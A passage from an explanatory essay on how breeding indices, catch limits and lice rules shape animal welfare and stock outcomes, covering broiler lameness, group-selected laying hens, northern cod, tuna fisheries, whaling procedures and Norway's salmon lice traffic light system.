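The last would cut the stocking density of a house at 39 kilograms per square metre, the middle cap under EU law, by almost half. Stocking limits are therefore a weak tool for this harm. However, these are associations across farms, and breed was far from the only factor. At one company, 8.5% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit, compared with 23 to 30% at the other four.

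A survey of one period also has no unselected flock to serve as a comparison, as the Minnesota cows did, so it can't show how much of the lameness came from breeding. Later evidence is mixed. The review *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers* attributes leg problems largely to breeding for rapid growth. The Danish study *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* found leg disorders in more than 10% of birds that had died or been culled, with no significant difference between types of production. This only partly contradicts the earlier work, because examining dead birds can't show how the survivors walk.

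Kestin published a survey of leg weakness in 1992. If growth began to accelerate around 1958, as the fifty-year span implies, broilers had by then been growing faster, and suffering for it, for over thirty years. Unlike the fertility revision, a correction here would probably make production more expensive. Knowles and colleagues expect the husbandry changes they identify to reduce growth and output, and the farmer or the shopper would have to pay for that.

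Breeders can also correct the index by adding a trait for walking or giving it more weight. This takes labour because a trained observer has to watch each bird walk a few metres. Knowles and colleagues hoped that the EU's broiler directive would push companies towards sturdier birds, because a farm with high mortality would lose its right to stock more densely. A legal limit on farms that doesn't mention breeding could therefore change the weights breeders use.

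### Scoring the cage instead of the hen

Laying hens sometimes peck their cage-mates to death. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* reports mortality of 22 to 37% in one set of crossbred hens with intact beaks, and 2 to 3% with trimmed beaks. Egg producers trim beaks and dim the lights to control pecking, which are examples of what Rollin called technological sanders. Trimming hurts the hen and hides a fault in how breeders score birds.

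Suppose nine hens share a cage, and one of them bullies the others away from the feed. She lays 10 extra eggs a year and costs each of the other eight 5 eggs. Her own record says +10, so a breeder who scores individuals keeps her. Her total effect is

direct effect + (n − 1) × effect on each cage-mate = 10 + 8 × (−5) = −30

If a hen's daughters inherit her habit of pecking other hens, a cage full of them will lay 30 fewer eggs per hen than a cage of hens that don't peck. Scoring hens in single cages doesn't help, because a hen that lives alone has no other hens to peck.

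Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, changed the unit being scored to the family. Starting in 1982, he housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected them all based on their cage's performance. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens in single-hen cages. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

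Annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred days. Longer survival alone would have raised the annual total to about 180 eggs. Muir did not need to include aggression as a separate trait, because the harm it caused already lowered the cage's egg count.

His control hens lived alone, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to unselected hens in shared cages over the same years. In *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014), his research group describes a later comparison that fills much of that gap. The researchers put three lines with untrimmed beaks into 12-bird cages under full light and counted deaths up to 58 weeks of age.

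| Line | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Commercial line, after about 20 more years of selection on individual output | 89% |
| Unselected hens from the original stock | 54% |
| Muir's group-selected line | 20% |

Selection on individuals had made the hens more dangerous to one another. The ranking for eggs was different in single cages, where the commercial line laid the most. Each line did best in the kind of housing where breeders had scored it.

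Selecting animals on their own records can work better when relatives are housed together. In another experiment, the group selected quail for weight on each bird's own record. When half-siblings shared a cage, that record also reflected how a bird's relatives treated it. These quail became heavier, and 6.6% died. In cages filled at random, selection produced no significant gain in weight, and 8.5% died.

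Muir concluded that his hens' well-being had improved. That is fair with respect to deaths and injuries, but this kind of breeding adapts hens to the cage. A conventional cage has no nest or dust bath, and a hen could miss both without laying fewer eggs or dying sooner.

Group scoring reduced deaths and raised egg production in Muir's figures. A farm that already trims beaks would gain much less, because it loses few hens to pecking, and its hens continue to have their beaks trimmed. *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare* states that breeding companies won't select against harmful behaviour unless the change also benefits production, and it describes group scoring as promising because it can do both. Some companies have moved partway towards this. The layer programme in *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* records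 mortality in both single and group cages, and feather condition in group cages, where hens can damage each other's feathers by pecking.

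## Fishery records: catch rules and their side effects

A catch limit can change a fish stock within a few years, rather than the decades a breeding index takes to change a herd. Fisheries bodies have set limits for cod in the northwest Atlantic since the early 1970s, so the records include both collapses and recoveries. People run this system too, from estimating the stocks to enforcing the limits.

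### Maximum sustainable yield

Many catch limits aim at *maximum sustainable yield* (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can replace every year. In the growth formula behind Clark's extinction result, F(x) = r x (1 − x/K), yearly growth is proportional to x times (K − x). Those two quantities always add up to K, so their product is largest when each is K/2, half the carrying capacity. Growth is then

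MSY = r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4

If K is 400,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the stock grows fastest at 200,000 tonnes, and the fleet can land 40,000 tonnes a year.

A fixed catch of 40,000 tonnes a year leaves no margin for poor spawning seasons. Suppose a few of them cut the stock from 200,000 tonnes to 150,000. The stock grows by only 37,500 tonnes in the next year, but the fleet still takes 40,000, and the gap widens until the fish run out in the seventeenth year. A fleet that takes 20% of the stock each year would also land 40,000 tonnes from a stock of 200,000, but it would take only 30,000 from the reduced stock, which would then recover.

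Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, attacked maximum sustained yield (MSY) as a goal. Heavy fishing leaves few old fish, so the stock depends on a few young generations and can collapse if one or two of them fail. When a fleet catches several local populations together, a fishing rate that suits the productive ones can wipe out the weakest. Managers also can't maximize the yields of both cod and the small fish that cod eat. In a mock epitaph in verse, Larkin complained that MSY set yields too high and didn't specify how to divide the catch.

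### A rule with thresholds

Many harvest control rules lower the percentage when the stock is small. Canada's default rule, which Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested on simulated walleye, reduces it in a straight line to zero between 80% and 40% of a reference size. If that size is the 200,000 tonnes in the example, the share for an estimate B between the two thresholds is

20% × (B − 80,000) / (160,000 − 80,000)

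| Estimated stock, tonnes | Share allowed | Catch limit, tonnes | Yearly growth, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 25,600 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 120,000 | 10% | 12,000 | 33,600 |
| 160,000 | 20% | 32,000 | 38,400 |
| 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Under the rule, a depleted stock grows by much more than the fleet takes, so it rebuilds if the estimate is right. Suppose scientists report 160,000 tonnes when only 96,000 exist. The fleet lands 32,000 tonnes, over eight times the 3,840 that the rule would allow for the true stock, and the stock shrinks. The rule protects depleted stocks by cutting the catch steeply as the estimate falls, but this steep slope also turns an error in the estimate into a proportionally larger error in the catch.

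### Northern cod

An error of that size occurred in the northern cod fishery off Labrador and northeastern Newfoundland, once the world's largest cod fishery. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 140,000 in 1978. Canada extended its waters to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and adopted a cautious rule under which fishing would kill roughly 15%, and later 18%, of the catchable fish each year.

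In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy give the government assessors' own account of what went wrong. Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but research surveys consistently indicated a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The assessors usually chose an estimate midway between the two, though they had no reason to weight them equally. When the survey result jumped in 1986, they attributed the low results of 1984 and 1985 to cold water, trusted the high one, and in 1987 estimated the stock at 1.5 million tonnes.

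Later assessments put the 1986 stock at about 60% of the earlier estimate. A typical catch of 250,000 tonnes had therefore taken about 28% of the fish by weight, not the 17% managers had thought. With the corrected figures, the rule implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which the assessors expected to hold the stock steady for a year.

Catch rates rose partly because the stock grew until about 1984 and partly, according to Baird and colleagues, because fleets became more efficient. Fish behaviour could also keep catch rates high as the stock shrank. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of survey tows that brought up very little cod rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992. The share that hit dense patches stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, so a captain who could find those patches would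 have seen little change in catch rates.

Catch rates from other fishing gear gave an earlier warning. In *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, inshore crews reported that catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Misuse of catch rates may also explain less of the collapse than people often suppose. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-estimated the stock from surveys alone and found that catch rates had inflated the estimate in some years. But it found no evidence that a wrong assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size contributed significantly to the collapse.

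The spawning stock fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to 22,000 tonnes in 1992, according to estimates in Myers and Cadigan (1994), *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*. Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992, initially for two years, and reopened it in 2024.

Scientists still disagree about how much of the loss fishing caused. Many assessors at the time blamed a sudden wave of natural deaths in the unusually cold winter of 1991. Myers and Cadigan tested this explanation and found that a survey that overcounts three-year-old cod usually overcounts four-year-olds in the same year, so a single odd survey can look like a change in the whole stock. Once they allowed for these shared errors, the evidence for a jump in natural deaths that winter disappeared. Data from 1993 did suggest higher natural mortality from 1991 on, but they distrusted that result because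 the model fitted badly. They concluded that fishing had been heavy enough to cause the collapse whether or not natural mortality had risen.

*Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) argues that cod also moved south in the early 1990s, including in places where nobody was fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest assessment, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), again supports the natural explanation. In its model, natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which 92% would die within a year even without fishing. Capelin, the small fish that northern cod depend on, had collapsed in 1991.

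These accounts are partly compatible, since natural deaths could have finished off a stock that fishing had already depleted. Unrecorded catches make the two causes harder to separate, because fish that crews discard dead look like natural deaths in the data. *Why do fish stocks collapse* found evidence consistent with such discarding before Canadian cod stocks collapsed. The 2026 model does allow for under-reporting.

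The assessment puts the spawning stock of northern cod at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70% chance that it is in the "healthy zone", which by its figures begins at about 475,000 tonnes. In the late 1970s, managers were aiming for 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. Oceana Canada, a campaign group, objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* that the new status comes largely from changed benchmarks. Fisheries and Oceans Canada partly agrees, saying that the stock's apparent status has improved more than its biomass alone supports. The thresholds depend on estimates of natural mortality and body weight, so if the sea produces less cod, the standard for a healthy stock can fall.

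Fishing has killed under 5% of older northern cod a year since 2004, yet the stock stopped growing from 2016 to 2024. A catch limit can't bring back the capelin that cod eat. Northern cod now has thresholds, but Canada has not defined a target or a fishing rate, so the stock still lacks a complete harvest rule. The neighbouring cod stock to the south has an adopted procedure, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026).

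### Discards

A trawl that targets haddock also catches cod. If the cod limit applies only to what a vessel brings ashore, the crew can use up its cod quota, keep fishing for haddock and throw any further cod overboard, mostly dead or dying. The recorded catch then stays within the limit while the cod stock keeps shrinking.

European ministers set the catch limit for cod west of Scotland at zero for 2013, with an allowance for small accidental catches. According to the Scottish Government's *Fish and Shellfish Stocks* (2013), the total catch, including discards, was 12 times the reported landings, so landings alone would have left out eleven-twelfths of the catch. The ratio was still 12 in the 2014 edition and 9 in the 2015 edition, and each edition concluded that the limits had not controlled mortality.

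The European Union responded with a rule, phased in from 2015, that requires crews to bring unwanted fish ashore. The rule moves the limit from landings to catches, which is closer to what matters, but it also gives crews a reason to discard fish where nobody can see them. An official evaluation in April 2026 found that discarding continues and that the rule has not delivered the expected improvements, partly because of weak implementation (The Brussels Times, *EU fisheries policy falls short as fish stock recovery lags*, 2026).

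Discards can also become an argument for a higher limit. NFFO's *TAC setting science must change if discards are to become manageable*, written for the English fishing industry, defends the 2024 limit for cod in the North Sea and nearby waters. Scientific advice implied a 17% cut, but Britain, Norway and the EU agreed on a 15% increase, which put the limit 39% above the advice. They did so partly because a cut would have led to large-scale discarding or tied up the fleet. Those are real problems, but a limit that rises whenever crews can't avoid a species does little to protect it. The scientific advisers later recommended a catch of zero for the same cod.

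### Dolphins and floating objects

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath herds of dolphins. Crews look for the dolphins, chase them with speedboats and draw a net around both dolphins and tuna. In 1986 this killed roughly 130,000 dolphins. The governments involved agreed on limits in 1992, and a later treaty capped deaths at 5,000 a year for the entire fleet. Each large vessel carries an observer and gets its own share of the cap. A vessel that uses up its share must stop setting nets around dolphins until the next year. Recorded deaths fell to about 3,600 in 1993 and have since dropped to around 1,000 a year.

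The limits on dolphin deaths worked very well as a harm budget. Crews still set nets around dolphins thousands of times a year, so most of the improvement came from releasing the animals alive. Each vessel had its own limit, which gave its captain a reason to learn how to do this. The death count leaves out the stress of the chase and the calves that lose their mothers during it.

Some effort also moved elsewhere, as the limits and "dolphin-safe" labels made tuna that swim without dolphins more attractive. Young tuna gather under logs and rafts, along with many other species. Rough but widely quoted estimates from the 1990s compare the two methods:

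| Killed per 10,000 nets | Around dolphins | Around floating objects |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 4,000 | 25 |
| Small tuna | 70,000 | 130 million |
| Sharks | almost none | over 100,000 |

By these figures, a fleet that switched methods would kill tens of thousands of small tuna and a few dozen sharks for each dolphin it spared. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a dolphin's death counts compared with a tuna's, which the cap does not address. The dolphin rules caused only part of the shift. Rafts with satellite buoys make tuna easy to find, so this kind of fishing would probably have grown anyway.

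### Testing a rule against wrong models

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) took measurement error more seriously than most fisheries bodies. In the 1980s it paused commercial whaling, partly because scientists could not calculate safe limits from such uncertain data. Its scientists then spent eight years developing a procedure that would tolerate the uncertainty, as Hammond and Donovan describe. At its core is the *catch limit algorithm*, which works in four steps:

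1. It takes the history of catches and the numbers of whales from sighting surveys, with their margins of error. It does not use whalers' catch rates.
2. It fits a simple population model, giving more weight to combinations of growth rate and stock size that match the data better.
3. For each combination, it calculates a catch. If D is the stock as a share of carrying capacity and μ is its productivity, the catch is zero when D is 0.54 or less, and otherwise 3μ(D − 0.54) times the number of whales.
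4. It ranks the results and picks one somewhat below the middle, so vague surveys tend to produce small catches.

For 100,000 whales and a μ of 0.02, the third step gives a catch limit of 1,560 when D is 0.8 and 360 when D is 0.6. If the whales go unsurveyed for long enough, the limit shrinks towards zero, which gives whalers a reason to pay for surveys.

The scientists chose these details by *management strategy evaluation*. A computer simulates a true stock and a flawed survey of it. The rule sets a catch from the survey result alone, the program removes those animals from the true stock, and the cycle repeats for a simulated century. Researchers run this simulation thousands of times on many models of the stock, including ones that contradict the rule's assumptions. In one kind of trial that the IWC describes, the sea's carrying capacity halves over 100 years. The scientists then grade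 the rule's performance as acceptable, borderline or unacceptable.

The aim is a rule that does tolerably well under all the models, which is also one of Boettiger's remedies for the Forecast Trap. The designers must still choose how cautious to make the rule. They adjust the algorithm until a slow-growing simulated stock has a median size of 60%, 66% or 72% of carrying capacity after 100 years (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006). A lower figure permits more whaling, and no simulation can determine which is right. Aldrin and colleagues extended the test to 300 years because the simulated populations had not settled after 100.

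With this method, researchers can compare only the rules that somebody proposes, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out, and can test them only against problems that somebody thinks of. Rules also don't transfer automatically between species. When McHugh tried the whaling procedure on a simulated long-lived fish with rare, very large generations, the level at which it stops fishing first needed adjusting. The adjusted procedure closed the fishery much less often than a standard threshold rule, with similar catches.

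The commission's scientists unanimously recommended the algorithm in 1993, according to the US National Marine Fisheries Service. The commission accepted the full procedure in 1994 but has never put it into effect, because its members still disagree about whether commercial whaling should resume. Norway uses the algorithm for its minke hunt.

### Tuna rules since 2017

Tuna fisheries have since taken up the method. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a harvest rule for North Atlantic albacore in 2017, a tested procedure for bluefin in 2022 and one for northern swordfish in 2024 (ICCAT, 2024).

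The fishing blog One Angler's Voyage (2025) explains that the bluefin procedure combines several measures of abundance into a weighted average for each side of the Atlantic and sets the allowed catch at a fixed proportion of that average. In simulations, it gave each stock a 60% chance of being neither overfished nor subject to overfishing over 30 years. This is a lenient chance constraint, since it accepts a 40% chance of failure.

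For 2026–28 the procedure produced limits of 48,403 tonnes in the east, up 19%, and 2,568 tonnes in the west, down 6%, according to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*. A new genetic method, which estimates the number of adults from how often samples include a parent and its offspring, suggested that the western stock was larger than assumed in the simulations. ICCAT's scientists could not agree whether this was an "exceptional circumstance" that would justify departing from the rule. They also offered a retuned version, which raised the western limit to 2,963 tonnes and cut the eastern one to 45,191.

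The commission set the western limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, which is above both figures and exactly 120% of the procedure's output of 2,568 tonnes. Under the procedure, catches count as exceptional only when they exceed 120% of its output, and ICCAT (2025) cites this tolerance in the decision. Negotiators turned an allowance for overshooting into the limit, so any further overshoot now counts as exceptional. The genetic evidence makes this less reckless than it looks, and ICCAT has promised to follow the procedure strictly for 2029–31. But the procedure had been in force for only three years when ICCAT's members first set a limit above its output.

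The definition of a catch is also in dispute. The United States plans to report its recreational catches of western bluefin without counting them against its quota. The EU objects that the procedure used to set the quota accounts for all deaths from fishing.

It is too early to credit these rules with recoveries. Atlantic bluefin catches fell from about 63,000 tonnes in 2007, nearly half of them unreported at the time, to 12,000 in 2011, and had climbed back to 37,800 by 2022, the year ICCAT adopted the procedure. That recovery followed older, cruder limits. Pacific bluefin also recovered before its rule was adopted. The stock had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population a decade ago and recovered under a rebuilding plan, according to De Augustinis (2026) in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree*. In September 2026, the eastern Pacific's tuna commission adopted a rule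 that cuts catches automatically if the stock declines again. The western Pacific's commission has since adopted the same rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Ligaiula (2026) reports in *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*.

A catch limit may do little where countries can't agree on how to share it. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that catches of Atlantic yellowfin have exceeded the limit for 12 years, and that in November 2026 ICCAT's members again failed to divide it among themselves.

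### Tonnes and individual fish

Nearly all of these rules measure catch in tonnes, and a tonne might be five large bluefin or 50,000 anchovies. Northern cod have become smaller for their age since 2015, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada notes that a given weight of catch therefore removes more fish. If the average fell from 2 kilograms to 1.5, the same 42,867 tonnes authorized for 2025–26 would mean about 29 million deaths instead of 21 million.

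The rules also ignore how fish die. Nets crush some of them, the change in pressure on the way up injures others, and many of those that reach the deck alive suffocate or die while crews gut them. A fishery that keeps its stock at the size for MSY can kill more tonnes of fish a year, indefinitely, than it could at any other size. Whether this adds to suffering overall depends on how the fish would otherwise die. Either way, rules could limit how long a net stays in the water or require crews to stun large fish as they come aboard. ICCAT's 2025 plan for western bluefin regulates quotas, minimum sizes, tagging and monthly reports, but not how crews kill the fish.

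## Salmon farming records: Norway's lice limits

Norway limits the number of salmon lice on farmed salmon, largely to protect wild salmon, and farms meet the limit with treatments that injure and kill farmed fish. Salmon lice are small parasitic crustaceans that feed on a salmon's mucus, skin and blood. Farmed fish carry about 99% of the adult female salmon lice in Norwegian waters. The larvae drift out of the cages and attach to young wild salmon, some of which die slowly from their wounds.

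### A cap per fish and a limit per area

The older of Norway's two rules caps the average number of adult female lice per farmed fish at 0.5. The cap falls to 0.2 for six weeks in spring, when young wild salmon, called *smolts*, leave the rivers for the sea. Farms count the lice on a sample of fish and report the results every week.

Because the cap applies per fish, the total number of lice can grow with the industry even if every farm complies. An average site held about 800,000 salmon in 2025, according to the Norwegian Veterinary Institute's yearly review, *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025* (Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). At a cap of 0.2 adult female lice per fish, a site that size is allowed up to 160,000 of them, and a new site of the same size nearby is allowed another 160,000.

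Since 2017 a second rule, the *traffic light system*, has limited how much fish each of the coast's 13 production areas may hold. Every second year, the government gives each area a colour based on the estimated share of migrating wild smolts killed by lice. The steering group of scientists that advises the ministry lists three categories of smolt deaths, low, moderate and high, which correspond to the colours (Styringsgruppen, 2019).

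| Smolts killed by lice | Colour | Farming capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Green | May grow by up to 6% |
| 10–30% | Yellow | Stays the same |
| Over 30% | Red | The government may cut it by up to 6% |

The steps are small. If smolt deaths rose and fell in proportion to the amount of farmed fish, a 6% cut would lower them from 33% to 31%, and the area would still be red. Three such cuts would lower them to about 27%. Farms can reduce the number of lice per fish much faster, and the prospect of growth is supposed to encourage them to do so. But the colour applies to the whole area, with 43 active salmon sites on average, so a farm that pays for better lice control shares the reward with all its neighbours.

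The colours depend only on wild fish. An area can turn green however many farmed salmon die there.

### Estimating deaths among wild smolts

Nobody can count the smolts that die at sea, so scientists estimate their number with a chain of models:

1. From the lice counts, the number of fish and the water temperature at each farm, they estimate how many larvae it releases.
2. An ocean model called Norkyst calculates the currents, and a second model, LADiM, moves virtual larvae along with them.
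3. The drifting larvae give a map of how many there are at each place and time.
4. Virtual smolts leave 401 rivers and pick up lice as they swim through the mapped water. The model then estimates how many die.

Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's Institute of Marine Research, produces the maps to supplement field observations. In *Lakselus på vill laksefisk 2025*, a presentation on the monitoring, Karlsen, Nilsen and Serra-Llinares (2025) describe how researchers collect those observations. They trawl for migrating smolts and use genetic tests to trace each one to its home river. They catch sea trout in traps, and in two districts they keep fish in small cages to measure how many lice attach.

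An expert group then weighs the models and observations for each area. Its most recent assessment is Stige, Vollset and colleagues (2025), *Produksjonsområdebasert vurdering av lakselusindusert villfiskdødelighet 2025*. The steering group uses this assessment to advise the ministry, which chooses the colour.

The first step relies on farms to count their own lice. Suppose lice kill 33% of an area's smolts, but farms report 20% too few lice. If the estimated death rate falls in proportion, it will be about 26%, and the area will be rated yellow instead of red. Field observations might reveal the error, but they cover less of the coast and season than the models do.

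### What delousing does to farmed salmon

Farms once controlled lice mainly with medicines, but lice have become widely resistant to them. Non-medicinal methods made up 8% of delousing operations in 2012 and more than 74% in 2019. By 2025 farms used them more than six times as often as medicines. There are three main kinds:

- *Thermal* delousing puts the salmon in water of about 28 to 34 °C for 20 to 30 seconds. A louse is so small that it heats up much faster than the fish, and it falls off.
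- *Mechanical* delousing removes lice with water jets or brushes.
- *Freshwater* delousing keeps the salmon in fresh water for several hours, usually in the tanks of a ship called a well boat.

Before any of these treatments, the farm withholds feed, crowds the fish together and pumps them out of the cage. This handling may do more harm than the treatment itself, according to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Optimalisering av avlusningsstrategier* (2023), which reports tank experiments on all three methods.

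In the first round, the institute's researchers divided 450 tagged salmon among three tanks and infected them with lice. They tested 30-second baths at 28 and 34 °C, water jets, a freshwater bath and several combinations. Control fish went through the same netting and transfers without the treatment. Welfare declined in every treated group. The 34 °C bath led to the worst welfare, the slowest growth and the thinnest fish, while the other treated groups showed no consistent difference from these controls.

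The hotter bath also had little lasting advantage. A day after treatment, it had removed nearly all the mobile lice, which include the adult females. Three weeks later, fish from the 34 °C bath had about as many lice as those from the 28 °C bath, probably because young lice attached to the skin had survived and matured. The treatments that included fresh water worked best over the three weeks. This comparison is rough, since lice could move between fish in the shared tanks and the freshwater bath lasted about 20 hours, far longer than on farms. Still, the results suggest a problem with the cap, because a farm that must reduce its count of adult females this week has a reason to choose the hottest water, even if the benefit is gone within a month.

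The institute also followed commercial farms through a production cycle. Deaths increased after every kind of handling and delousing, and increased most after well-boat operations that included thermal and mechanical treatment. The institute cites other research that found non-medicinal treatments raise mortality more than medicines do. An epidemiological study by the Norwegian Veterinary Institute found a higher risk of pasteurellosis, a bacterial disease, at sites that had used thermal or mechanical delousing, but not at sites that had used fresh water.

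About half of Norway's salmon sites voluntarily record why their fish die. In 2025 they attributed 11% of deaths to non-medicinal delousing and another 13% to unspecified handling injuries, some of which probably also came from delousing. If the other sites had the same pattern, delousing killed at least 6 million salmon that year. Many of the survivors have torn fins, missing scales or damaged eyes and gills.

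Salmon mortality varies along the coast. Havforskningsinstituttet (2024) found that in areas 2 to 4, in western Norway, 23 to 27% of the salmon put to sea in 2019–22 died before harvest. It attributed this partly to more lice and disease there, and partly to the fish tolerating delousing less well than those farther north.

Salmon show pain-like reactions in water above 28 °C, but thermal delousing works best at the temperatures that are worst for the fish. Norway's Food Safety Authority announced a ban on the method but didn't carry it out. Treatment has become somewhat milder. In a 2025 survey by Moldal and colleagues, 33% of fish health workers gave 33–34 °C as the usual temperature for thermal delousing on its own, down from 41% a year earlier.

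Farms also put wrasse and lumpfish, known as *cleaner fish*, into the cages to eat lice, a method that harms these fish. In 2025 farms stocked about 19 million, down from 48 million in 2021, and recorded 12.7 million deaths. The death count includes cleaner fish that staff removed during delousing or harvest, so it doesn't show how many died of poor conditions.

### Why deaths fell as treatments rose

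In 2025 farms reported a record 3,918 treatment weeks with non-medicinal methods, about 700 more than the year before, according to SalmonBusiness' *New fish health report flags climate-driven challenges for salmon producers*. Warm water had helped the lice multiply, but fewer farmed salmon died.

| Year | Salmon recorded dead at sea | Annual mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 54.1 million | 15.5% |
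| 2022 | 56.8 million | 16.1% |
| 2023 | 62.8 million | 16.7% |
| 2024 | 57.8 million | 15.4% |
| 2025 | 54.9 million | 14.2% |

The last column gives the chance that a salmon that spent the whole year at sea would die. The Veterinary Institute adds up the average monthly death rates and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 − e^(−sum of monthly rates)

In 2025 the rates added up to about 0.153, or 1.3% a month, which gives 14.2%.

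The recorded causes of death explain much of the puzzle. The table applies each cause's share of deaths at the reporting sites to all salmon deaths at sea. The estimates are rough because those sites may not be typical.

| Recorded cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 15.4 million | 18.4 million |
| Infectious disease | 19.1 million | 15.4 million |
| Jellyfish, algae and other environmental causes | 4.9 million | 2.4 million |
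| Unknown | 12.3 million | 15.0 million |
| All others | 6.1 million | 3.7 million |

On these figures, deaths from injuries rose by about a fifth while non-medicinal treatments rose by 24%. Falling deaths from other causes offset the increase. Winter ulcer, an infection caused by the bacterium *Moritella viscosa*, fell from 13% of recorded deaths to about 4%, probably because nearly all salmon put to sea in 2025 had received a new vaccine. Jellyfish also did much less damage. The overall improvement is therefore compatible with more harm from delousing. Some of the change may come from how staff record deaths, since the unknown category also grew.

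Treatment weeks are also a poor measure of how many fish go through the pumps. A site reports one treatment week whether it treats one cage or all of them. Farms are putting larger smolts to sea, which shortens their time in the cages and means fewer treatments per fish. This could have moved some deaths to the tanks on land, but recorded deaths there also fell, from 46.3 million in 2024 to 43.3 million in 2025.

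Some dead fish may be missing from the death figures. Farms sort their losses into dead, discarded at slaughter, escaped and "other", and only the first group counts toward the mortality rate. Salmon losses under "other" rose from 3.4 million in 2021 to about 10 million in both 2024 and 2025. Moldal and colleagues write that farms may now be recording fish as "other" that they would once have recorded as dead. The two categories together rose from 57.5 million in 2021 to about 65 million in 2025, so the long-term record looks worse than the mortality rate suggests. But "other" losses barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so they can't explain the latest fall in mortality. In area 3, mortality fell from 25.7% in 2023 to 15.2% in 2025 without any increase in "other" losses, so the improvement there is probably real.

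Slaughter vessels may create another gap in the records. These ships can kill weak salmon beside the cage before delousing, or afterwards if the fish do not tolerate the treatment. Critics worry that this hides deaths and makes farms more willing to treat fish that are too weak. Some fish health workers told the Veterinary Institute that emergency slaughter after delousing no longer happens because it is hard to justify. The institute wants farms to register fish slaughtered this way separately.

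### The 2026 colours and the dispute over them

WeAreAquaculture's *Norway updates “traffic light” aquaculture zones, prompting industry backlash* reports that in June 2026 the government rated three areas green, nine yellow and one red. The green areas, one in the far south and two in the far north, could grow by 8,300 tonnes in total. Area 3, between Karmøy and Sotra in the west, would lose up to 5,300 tonnes, its third cut under the system. The government sent the changes out for consultation until 31 July.

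The colours have little to do with how farmed fish fare. Area 4 received a yellow light although 20.1% of its farmed salmon died in 2025, the highest rate in the country. The only red area was Area 3, where the rate had fallen to 15.2%.

In area 9, Vestfjorden and Vesterålen, the experts judged the impact of lice moderate in 2024 but found low and moderate impact equally likely in 2025. The fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, chose yellow, giving most weight to the condition of the wild fish and the risk that the impact would grow. She was concerned that more areas than before were yellow, and said that the traffic lights were never meant to solve the lice problem alone.

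Two industry associations objected to the cut. Sjømat Norge called it a "political choice", because the regulation allows the government to reduce capacity in a red area but does not require it. It estimated that the cut would result in nearly 500 lost jobs and almost 700 million kroner a year in lost value. Sjømatbedriftene wanted the government to freeze the system everywhere except in green areas, arguing that the estimates of infection and smolt deaths are too uncertain to justify cuts. The estimates are uncertain, but this is also true in green areas, where the association would still let farms grow.

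Juliana Figueira Haugen and Jon Olaf Olaussen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology published a study of Norway's traffic light system based on 23 interviews with people from industry, government, environmental groups, fishing and research. According to SalmonBusiness' *New research questions effectiveness of Norway’s traffic light system*, the interviewees broadly agreed that the regulations don't work as intended. Their strongest complaint was that lice are the only criterion, so escapes, pollution, disease and the deaths of farmed fish don't count. The researchers also found that regulators have little ability to check the lice counts, stock sizes and escapes that farms report. Twenty-three interviews can't show how common these views are, but people with opposing interests shared them.

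Moldal and colleagues write that farms delouse heavily partly to avoid production cuts under the traffic light system. They criticize a scheme that lets a farm escape a cut in a red area, or grow in a yellow one, if it meets strict lice conditions. Until September 2023, farms could use non-medicinal delousing as often as they liked to meet them. Now each fish may go through at most six such treatments. The Veterinary Institute knows of no public evidence that salmon can undergo six treatments with acceptable welfare, although the law requires farms to use only methods whose effects on welfare are documented.

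Farms that qualify don't seem to delouse more than others. In areas 3 and 4, the 42 sites that qualified in 2025 averaged 3.8 treatment weeks per production year, compared with 6.1 at other sites, although they more often treated the whole site at once. But some of them had lost up to 4% of their fish a month on average, or 39% over a year. An official salmon welfare protocol classes anything above 2% a month as very high. Moldal and colleagues propose requiring farms to pass a welfare check, covering survival, injuries and slaughter quality, before they may grow.

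### Proposed limits on lice and deaths

The Norwegian government wants to replace the traffic light system. A 2025 white paper proposed a quota on the lice larvae that farms release and a levy linked to fish deaths. SalmonBusiness reported that parliament dropped both ideas that June, but Moldal and colleagues describe the outcome as a postponement pending further study. Work on the quota has continued.

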